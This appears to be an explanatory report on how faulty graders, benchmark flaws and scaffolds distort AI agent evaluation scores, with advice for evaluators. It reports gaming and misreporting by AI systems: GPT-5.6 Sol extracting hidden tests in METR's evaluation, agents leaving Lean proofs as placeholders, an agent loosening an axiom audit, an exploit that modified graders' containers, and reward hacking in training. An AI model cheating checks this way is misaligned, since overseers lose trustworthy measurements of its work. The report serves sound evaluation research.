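If the benchmark's grader is the same check, or misses the same errors, the published score is the one in the second column. Going from one attempt to five then raises that score by 50 points, but the share of right answers by only 34 points. The gap is larger on harder tasks. For a model that is right 5% of the time, five attempts would raise the score from 24% to 75%, but the share of right answers only from 5% to about 16%.

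When only the grader is faulty, the agent gets no signal from the fault, and the score can move either way.

### Which way the SWE-bench faults move the score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests depend on details missing from the description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests check functionality that the description doesn't ask for. One description reports a single bug in a root-finding function, but the tests also cover two other bugs in it. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

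Both kinds of test reject good patches, which lowers the score. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%.

The audit was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches, because problems with such tests look solved and so would rarely have entered the sample. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate audit that found 26 problems with this fault among the 500.

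OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests need a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it passed because it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

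OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Coding agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which could be low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

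| Fault | How often the audits found it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details the description leaves open | 35.5% of the audited Verified problems | Lowers it |
| Tests cover requirements the description leaves out | 18.8% of the audited Verified problems | Lowers it |
| Description points to the wrong behaviour | Found in Pro, no separate figure | Lowers it |
| Tests miss part of the requested feature | 4.1% of Pro tasks (agents) or 9.4% (engineers) | Raises it |
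| Model saw the solution in training | Some Verified problems, in every model tested | Raises it |

The engineers labeled about a quarter of Pro tasks as having a fault that lowers the score. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 75%, but the best models reached 80.3%, so some models must pass tasks whose descriptions are incomplete. They may infer the missing details from the surrounding code, remember them or look them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

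These faults distort scaffold gains as well as scores. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, a scaffold that would add 30 points on sound tasks adds only 24. Leaked solutions inflate the gain from scaffolds that give the model more access to the web or the project's history. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an extreme case in which an exploit solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because the official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and relied on the output.

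### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Even sound tests cover only part of what a software project needs from a patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The Decoder reports in *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that the review covered 296 patches and involved four maintainers and three projects. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

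daily.dev's summary under the same title puts the maintainers' acceptance rate 24 percentage points below the test score on average. It lists the reasons for rejection as poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do what the issue asked. Only the last two are errors that better tests could have caught, so the tests' false-accept rate for working code is lower than the headline suggests.

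This gap can make a scaffold's gain look larger than it is. If a scaffold raises the test score from 60% to 80%, but maintainers would reject half of the passing patches with or without it, the share they would merge rises from 30% to 40%, a gain of 10 points instead of 20. METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on the models, because the agents had no chance to revise after a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would. An independent critic raised coding scores in the experiments described earlier, so a review step might also recover some of the rejected patches.

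### One model with three time horizons

An agent can also try to get a false accept. When METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

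The result depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a far larger difference than METR found between its own scaffolds and the commercial ones. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which determine a long horizon. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since a model that cheated might otherwise have solved the task honestly. METR considers none of the three values robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

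METR also thinks that a scaffold's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds could then get different scores from the same model because one discourages cheating more.

### Lean files that compile but state the wrong theorem

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to translate Python programs into Lean, write theorems that specify what each program should do, and prove them. Lean can check that a file is well formed and that a proof is complete, but not whether the theorem is a useful statement about the program. The benchmark therefore scores these properties separately on 176 evaluation units, and it includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 both with and without a scaffold.

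| System | Files that Lean accepts | Stated theorems fully proved | Match with the reference theorems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, one call, no feedback | 31% | 28% | 0.105 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 100% | 11% | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 100% | 24% | 0.102 |

The scaffold raised the share of files that compiled in Lean by 69 points but didn't change how well the theorems matched the intended ones. The share of theorems fully proved fell. Lean accepts placeholders in place of proofs, and the rules allowed them, so an agent could get a file to compile without finishing the proofs. The single call scored zero for proofs whenever its file didn't compile. In the files that did compile, it proved about 90% of its theorems, though those may have been easier tasks or theorems.

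The match figure is an average rating from a model judge, not a share of theorems. That judge was also Sonnet 4.6, and a separate model judge agreed only moderately with human raters. Because the agents never saw the references, a low rating can mean that the agent chose a different but reasonable theorem. The references are also incomplete, with only about 57% of their theorems fully proved.

Benchmark statements can be wrong too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks and their variants. They found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as theorems with a counterexample or with assumptions that contradict each other. Half were in ProverBench, whose files declared statements as axioms that a solver could cite. Other faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on natural numbers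 stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translated problem can change meaning without any error message.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed that these faults can lower or raise models' scores. Two specialised models solved none of 20 problems whose certified faults made them impossible to prove as written. After people corrected the problems by hand, one model solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, many statements were weaker than the original problems, and models' pass rates fell once people had repaired them. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can have a plausible overall score because the errors offset each other.

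### Why a pass can mislead

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that reason and act through code, lists verification under incomplete feedback as an open problem for scaffold builders. The danger is that an agent will treat a passing test as proof and stop looking for errors that the test doesn't cover.

In the retry model, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, the rate at which the check passes right answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If an agent's own tests pass every right patch and 70% of wrong ones, a pass raises a patch's chance of being right from 50% to 59%. Running the same tests again doesn't raise it further. In Lin and colleagues' study, patches often passed the agents' own tests on issues that the agents failed.

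*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, makes a broader argument about checks used as training rewards for coding agents. The team argues that every check only approximates what the user wants, and that training widens the gap because the model learns to exploit it. A good check would be easy to run at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to game. Unit tests are scalable and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of that intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful but easier to exploit, while expert review is faithful and hard to game but doesn't scale. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

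Its own training data support part of this. A model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of its attempts at software tasks, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, adding a quality judge and a monitor of the agent's behaviour cut the rate of tasks resolved through shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%. The rate resolved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two rates add up to the total pass rate, that total fell by nearly 8 points while the legitimate rate rose by 20, so the pass rate alone would have made the model look worse.

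The argument is weaker at run time, because the model's weights don't change during a task and a few dozen attempts optimize against a check far less than months of training do. But a model may already have habits from training, and a capable model may find a loophole on its first attempt, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Checks that agents write for themselves

When a task has no check, an agent can write one, and Yin and colleagues measured how often such programs reject valid work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested how much the scaffold matters when an agent writes a check. They had one model, GLM-5.2, write checking programs in seven ordinary scaffolds and in their own, Veritas. The model could not see reference solutions or the attempts that the programs would judge.

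Veritas adds three things to a coding agent. It provides a description of the evidence available to the checking program, since a program that relies on unavailable files can't run. It supplies a library of rules that task descriptions leave unstated, such as confirming with a customer before issuing a refund. It also provides nine short principles, one of which is to make each test as loose as possible while still separating right answers from wrong ones.

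The study uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. A missing verdict counts as an error.

| Benchmark | Seven ordinary scaffolds | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |
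| Terminal-Bench | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |

If half of the attempts are right and the program passes half, a kappa of 0.72 means 86% agreement and 0.47 means about 73%. The wide ranges for one model suggest that how well it writes checks depends partly on the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, the ordinary scaffolds lost most of their points because they often failed to deliver a working program.

The programs that did run erred mainly by rejecting right answers, which usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones. Their scores may still overstate their accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, they judged only the official fix, an empty patch, and the official fix with one added line removed. An empty patch is easier to reject than the plausible mistakes models often make. The team also used the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table to design Veritas, so the two terminal benchmarks are the fairer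 test.

### What a flawed check is still good for

A flawed check is still useful if it passes right answers more often than wrong ones, because a pass is then evidence that the answer is right. A compiler, for example, accepts most wrong programs, but a program it rejects is almost certainly broken, so a rejection is much stronger evidence than a pass.

Several weak checks can also make a fairly strong one if their errors are unrelated. If a model is right 30% of the time, and a check passes 95% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, 45% of the accepted answers will be right. Requiring answers to pass a second check with the same rates raises this to 61% if the two checks' errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 45% if the second check always makes the same mistakes as the first. A test suite and a reviewer who reads the request are therefore a better pair than two test suites written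 from the same misunderstanding.

A flawed grader can still rank two scaffolds correctly if its faults affect both equally. This assumption is reasonable when the scaffolds have the same tools and budget, but much less so when one can search the web or retry ten times as often.

### How to test a check

The most direct way to measure how much a check misses is to plant errors and count how many it catches. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which proves facts about a game from a formal model of its rules, did this for two checks, a Python program and a Lean procedure with an added audit of the theorem statements.

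| Planted error | Python program | Lean with audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof certificate | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Python and Lean models disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Theorem that is true only because it is empty | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule in the model of the game | Missed | Missed |
| Theorem about the wrong goal or model version | Missed | Missed |

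If the test had used only invalid certificates, the two would have looked equally good. The last two rows show where a person still has to compare the formal model with the real game.

Planted errors don't reveal false rejects. The procedure Zhang, Bai and colleagues used to vet official graders covers more. They confirmed that the grader accepted the reference solution, and that it passed some attempts and failed others. They also deleted one part of the grader to see whether the change showed up in the result of any attempt. If it didn't, the attempts weren't testing that part. They settled surprising verdicts by hand, and ran the grader three times to see whether it gave the same answer.

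Some faults can be tested for directly. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) looks for contradictory assumptions in Lean by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. The motivating case was a theorem that seemed to be a faithful translation until a review of its proof found such a contradiction. The project's checks are deliberately strict to avoid missing wrong statements, even if that means flagging some correct ones.

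Hidden tests show whether an agent has fitted its answer to the check. The evaluator writes two sets of tests for the same requirement, gives the agent one and grades with both. If the pass rate on the visible set rises with more attempts while the rate on the hidden set stays flat, the extra attempts are producing false accepts. The hidden set needs its own audit, as the SWE-bench cases show, and the agent must not have access to it. During the project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an agent loosened the list of axioms that an automatic audit allowed. Another audit caught the change 14 minutes later, and the project's records contain no other such case.

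Expert review is the slowest method, so evaluators usually apply it to a sample. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) runs automatic checks on every task and has people compare only the riskiest statements with the mathematics behind them. This finds faults efficiently but can't give an error rate, because the sample isn't random. Models can help choose what people review. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of known translation errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

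With a random sample from both the accepted and the rejected answers, an evaluator can correct the score itself:

true success rate = S × a + (1 − S) × b

S is the measured score, a is the share of accepted answers that reviewers find right, and b is the share of rejected answers that they find right. With a = 0.80 and b = 0.15, a measured score of 60% is corrected to 54%. The number of answers reviewed limits the precision of this correction. If reviewers read 50 accepted answers and find 40 right, a could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.90, and that uncertainty alone puts the corrected score anywhere from roughly 46% to 60%.

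The evaluator needs separate samples for the baseline and the scaffold. An agent that keeps retrying makes most of its extra attempts on the tasks it finds hardest, where false accepts are most common. Using the baseline's value of a for both runs would therefore tend to overstate what the scaffold adds.

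## Deciding how far to trust scores with and without a scaffold

Correcting a score for a faulty check doesn't show how much better the model could have done with more elicitation. Whether that matters depends on the agent's run-time check and on the decision the score will inform.

When the run-time check is strong, a bare-model score is a weak lower bound, because a better scaffold or a larger budget could raise it a lot. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much scaffold effort is enough. When the check is weak, scores with and without a scaffold tend to be close, provided both versions have the same documents and search tools. More scaffold effort is then unlikely to change the score much, and the evaluator should ask whether the test measures the real task. For example, a model could score 45% for its laboratory plans with or without a scaffold, and the evaluator still wouldn't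 know whether the plans work.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. Write down the decision that the score will inform, and the score that would change it.
2. Rate the run-time check with the rating sheet.
3. Run the baseline and a simple loop on a sample of tasks, with the same model, information and token budget.
4. If the check is strong, raise the budget and fix faults in the scaffold until the score stops rising.
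5. If the check is weak, compare the grader's verdicts with results from the real task, even if only for a few cases.
6. If the scaffold gain is small, find out why.
7. Accept the score, elicit more, or change the test.

The evaluator can accept a score when the highest score the model could plausibly reach would lead to the same decision. If a bank requires a score above 95% before an agent can file reports without review, and the agent scores 50% with little sign that it could do much better, a slightly better scaffold won't change the decision.

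The decision also determines which scaffold to test. If the score should predict performance in deployment, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing only the scaffold people will use. If it should show the model's maximum ability, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best score. The best of several noisy scores is partly luck, so a scaffold should not be scored on the tasks used to pick it or build it.

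### How much scaffold effort is enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats a model's score as a curve that depends on the token budget. Its *More compute, more capability* explains that if the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow security tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Because the tokens needed grow with the time a person would need, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. METR (2026) similarly argues that a raw score is enough if spending more barely changes it, but that otherwise the metric has to account for spending.

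McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, use a simple measure of whether a curve has levelled off:

remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

Remaining growth estimates how many points ten times the budget would add if the curve kept its current slope. Growth below 1 point counts as weak. If doubling the budget raises a score from 48% to 50%, the remaining growth is about 6.6 points and the evaluator should keep raising the budget. The threshold is strict, because growth below 1 point means that fewer than two runs in 500 succeeded in the second half of the budget. One lucky run can therefore decide whether growth counts as weak.

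On Terminal-Bench 2.0, all six models were still above the threshold at 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that a model grades with doctors' rubrics. On it, all six had levelled off within the usual budget of about 16,000 tokens.

A curve can also look flat because the scaffold stops the agent too early, through a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. The evaluator therefore has to read failed runs as well. Elicitation guidance from METR (2024), which also keeps development tasks separate from test tasks, sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

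| Failure | Meaning | Example | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A simple fix would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after trying on the development tasks |

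According to METR's *Autonomy evals guide*, evaluators can stop working on an agent's failures once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of other failure. They can also stop if they have addressed the five most important causes and new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation, and warns that the result may be too high if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

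METR counts a failure as spurious if the agent submitted its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. It suggests fixing this through training or a scaffold that reminds the agent to check. A reminder can work when the agent has tests to run, but not when the agent is planning an experiment and has no check to run.

### Why a measured gain can be small

A scaffold may seem to add little because the baseline is already close to the highest achievable score. If flawed tasks cap a benchmark at about 84% and the baseline scores 82%, even an excellent scaffold can raise the score by only about two points.

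A small gain from a scaffold may also mean that nobody has built one that works for this model and task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 records of test runs, which found refusals and faults in how agents used their tools. When an agent refuses a task or can't get its commands to run, its score is weak evidence of how much better the model could do.

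The grader may also be too coarse to detect an improvement. If it passes only reports that meet all ten requirements, a scaffold that raises the average number met from five to eight could leave the pass rate at zero. Graders can reject good answers for trivial reasons. METR staff read the runs in which Claude Code and Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds and found that the scoring code had disqualified some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

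To check whether a grader is too coarse, the evaluator can ask an expert to correct about 20 of the agent's answers and then grade both versions. If the corrected answers score hardly any higher, the grader would probably miss a scaffold's improvements too.

### A test with right-or-wrong feedback

A second test measures how much the lack of a check holds the agent back. The evaluator runs two versions of the same agent on a sample of tasks, with the same token budget and submission limit. After each submission, the *silent* version learns only that the scaffold has saved its answer, while the *told* version learns whether the answer was right. Both can then improve the answer or try something different.

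McFadyen and colleagues ran this comparison with six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each version. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the scaffold ended the run if a separate model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. A run counted as a success if any submission was right. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the pass mark was the median score. The table shows how many points repeated submission added to the first submission's score.

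| Benchmark | Tasks | Rise, silent | Rise, told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.2 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Answers on Humanity's Last Exam were easy to grade, but the agents had no tools, so they could not easily check their answers while working. Feedback told them whether each answer was right. On Terminal-Bench, agents can already check their work by running it, which probably explains why feedback added less.

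The silent version's score rises when an oracle picks the best submission, so the evaluator should also record the score of the last submission. The last submission scored lower on most of the benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It scored no lower on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the gain from feedback also depends on the model. On two sets of Python problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with right-or-wrong feedback over five attempts than with five independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the two scores differed by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions. If a check doesn't help one weak model, that is therefore poor evidence that it wouldn't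 help a stronger one.

On CLBench DKR, a set of domain reasoning tasks that a model grades with a rubric, right-or-wrong feedback helped by only about 1 point on average across six models. Yen and colleagues then measured how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt the model met in its best later attempt:

| What the model received | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
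| A right-or-wrong verdict | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

The models could fix most of the faults once they were told about them, so the small gain from a verdict didn't mean there was no room to improve. However, the critic with the rubric revealed part of the grading criteria. The 73.8% measures what the model can repair with that help, and a scaffold without the rubric may do no better than independent attempts.

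Any feedback from the grader can leak answers. The problem with multiple-choice questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment is worst with two options, where "wrong" gives the answer away, as *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) points out. With four, a model that guesses and never repeats a rejected option scores 75% within three submissions. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for their study. The following precautions limit the leak:

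- Use tasks with so many possible answers that ruling out a few hardly helps.
- Give a verdict only, without error messages, partial scores or the number of the failing test.
- Allow only a few submissions, and the same number in both versions.
- Where possible, take the verdict from one set of tests and the score from another.
- Leave the sample out of the final score.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) makes a similar comparison on programming problems, with up to eight further submissions in each version. Its feedback includes the number of the test that failed and a score out of 100, which helps the agent more but also leaks more information.

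The results of the two versions point to different next steps:

| Silent version | Told version | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises little | Rises a lot | The agent lacks a check that would help | Look for a usable run-time check |
| Rises a lot | Rises about as much | Extra attempts help, with or without a verdict | Find a better way to choose among answers |
| Flat, near the highest possible score | Flat | No headroom | Accept the score or use harder tasks |
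| Flat, far from the highest possible score | Flat | Faulty scaffold, coarse grader or a limit of the model | Read failed runs and grade the corrected answers |

### One evaluator, three fields

Suppose an evaluator is testing a new model for a government department. She samples 40 tasks in each of three fields and runs each task five times, allowing up to five submissions per run. All the numbers in this example are invented.

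| | Security exercises | Office analysis | Laboratory planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model with the same documents | 2% | 38% | 41% |
| Simple loop, first submission | 45% | 60% | 44% |
| Any of five submissions right, silent | 49% | 68% | 46% |
| Any of five submissions right, told | 50% | 71% | 47% |
| Score that would change the decision | 65% | 90% | 60% |

In security, the bare model's 2% shows only that it can't attack a system without tools. Telling the agent the verdict adds almost nothing, because it usually knows when it has found the flag. She therefore looks at the budget. Doubling it from 5 million to 10 million tokens raises the first-submission score from 45% to 52%, which implies about 23 points of remaining growth. In a fifth of the failed runs, the scaffold had also closed a connection that the agent still needed. A score of 65% is well within reach, so she decides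 to **elicit more**. She fixes the connection, raises the budget and tries a second scaffold, and meanwhile reports 52% as a lower bound.

In office analysis, the scaffold adds 22 points, mostly because the agent can calculate and reread the files. Choosing perfectly among five answers would raise the score only to 68%, and a verdict on each answer would raise it to 71%. With 40 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so a generous upper estimate is 85%, two standard errors above 71%. The department will drop human review only if the score is above 90%, so the evaluator accepts the 60% score for this purpose. If the threshold had been 70%, she would have had to try a separate critic first.

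In laboratory planning, all four scores lie between 41% and 47%, far from 100%, and the failed runs show no tool faults. She then asks a chemist to correct 20 of the plans, each with an error that would have ruined the experiment. The corrections raise the average rubric score by only 3 points, because the rubric checks whether a plan states the humidity but not whether the humidity is high enough for rust to form. The verdicts in the told version came from the same rubric, so they couldn't have helped either.

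She decides to change the test. The new rubric lists the conditions that must be right, and a laboratory runs a few of the quickest plans to see whether the new scores predict which ones work. Until then, she reports 44% as a score for written plans only.

### When to test again

A score can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because a new tool can make the field easier to check. The evaluator should plan to repeat the test if one of these appears:

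- **A simulator.** If chemists release an accurate corrosion simulator, an agent could test 50 coating plans in an afternoon.
- **An automated laboratory.** A robotic laboratory like Ginkgo's could open up other problems that now depend on people mixing samples by hand.
- **A formal library.** Once mathematicians have written a field's definitions and basic theorems in Lean, an agent can check proofs that it previously couldn't even state.
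- **A test suite or validator.** If a standards body publishes a validator for a file format, an agent can find errors that only the grader could detect before.

How far to trust a score also depends on whether the scaffold or its price has changed since the test. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in its own fixed scaffold, because commercial scaffolds change between releases and nobody can reproduce an old score after an update. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that prices fall about tenfold a year at fixed performance, so such a switch is equivalent to roughly two years of falling prices. A result that only a well-funded group could afford at the time of the test may therefore suddenly become cheap.

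The evaluator can first give the agent the new tool on the original sample and compare the score with the old one. If the new score is close to the score that would change the decision, she runs the full test.

### What evaluators and rules now ask for

METR designed its 2024 guidance with general autonomy in mind, but in principle the same guidance applies to every type of capability. The amount of effort it recommends depends on the failures that evaluators find, not on the field.

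AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for its teams working on cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, prevent data leakage, fix glaring failures and report both negative and positive results. They also consider the skills, expertise and computing resources of different malicious actors, so the elicitation can vary with the attacker.

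AISI comes closest to varying the effort by field. It suggests that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work, as in code, security and mathematics, and little where feedback is weak or absent, but it still lists this as an open question. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, concludes that cyber evaluators need large token budgets. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether more compute still lets agents solve new tasks. This would set the effort by measurement rather than by a rule for each field.

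The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to include a safety margin for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also report how they elicited the model and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. These could include a new simulator or automated laboratory.

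The Code of Practice's appendix on elicitation requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Examples include changing the compute budget, scaffold, tools and prompts. Evaluation methods must suit the risk, so effort can differ between cyber and biology, but the requirement doesn't tie effort to how easily an agent can check its work. The Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the law in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

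The Future of Life Institute also compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for their 2025 models. Only three developers mentioned any:

| Model | Reported for cyber | Reported for biology and other weapons risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, context resets and summaries, a code editor and a terminal | Five attempts on long virology questions, extended reasoning, prompts revised after failures, tools and scaffolds, a version trained not to refuse |
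| GPT-5 | Twelve attempts, tools | No method tied to this field |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, 10 to 50 parallel attempts, prompt engineering | Prompt engineering |

OpenAI also reported using scaffolds, prompting and special training "where relevant" without specifying the tests. Google DeepMind reported more methods for cyber than for biology, as a developer following the checkability claim would do, while Anthropic reported a long list for both. The comparison covers which methods the developers mentioned, not how much effort they spent or how many points each method added. It gives no sign that any of them chose methods by rating how well the agent could check its work.

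### What a score report should state

A score describes a model and scaffold together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) rates the repeatability of leaderboard rankings from 0 to 1. Repeatability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models alone. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the repeatability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, so a report has to name the scaffold no matter how large the benchmark is.

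*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a reporting framework that separates the model, the scaffold and the world. It also proposes a template with four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. The table applies both to scores with and without a scaffold.

| | Model | Scaffold | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact version, provider and test dates | Name, version and any changes | Task set, grader and supplied files |
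| Policy | Reasoning setting and safeguards | Tools, memory, retries and stopping rule | Network access and the checks the agent could run |
| Budget | Reasoning tokens per call | Total tokens, attempts, time and cost | Experiments or database queries allowed |
| Trace | The model's outputs | Actions taken and check results returned | Submitted work, grader verdicts and audits |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separating four outcomes: what the agent attempted, what it completed technically, what it completed within the rules, and what an outside party verified. An agent that captures a flag by attacking a computer outside the exercise would succeed technically but not within the rules.

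Readers also need the information behind the decision. That includes the baseline score, the checkability rating, the score at several budgets, the results of the silent and told versions, the estimated rate of false accepts, and the events that should trigger a new test. For the security exercises, the hypothetical evaluator's summary might read:

The model solved 52% of 40 exercises (standard error 8 points) in a simple loop with 10 million tokens per run. The score was still rising at that limit, and a connection fault in the scaffold affected a fifth of the failed runs. The 52% is therefore best treated as a lower bound, and it does not rule out the 65% threshold. The test should be repeated after the fault is fixed, and whenever the scaffold changes or a new tool lets the agent confirm each step of an attack.
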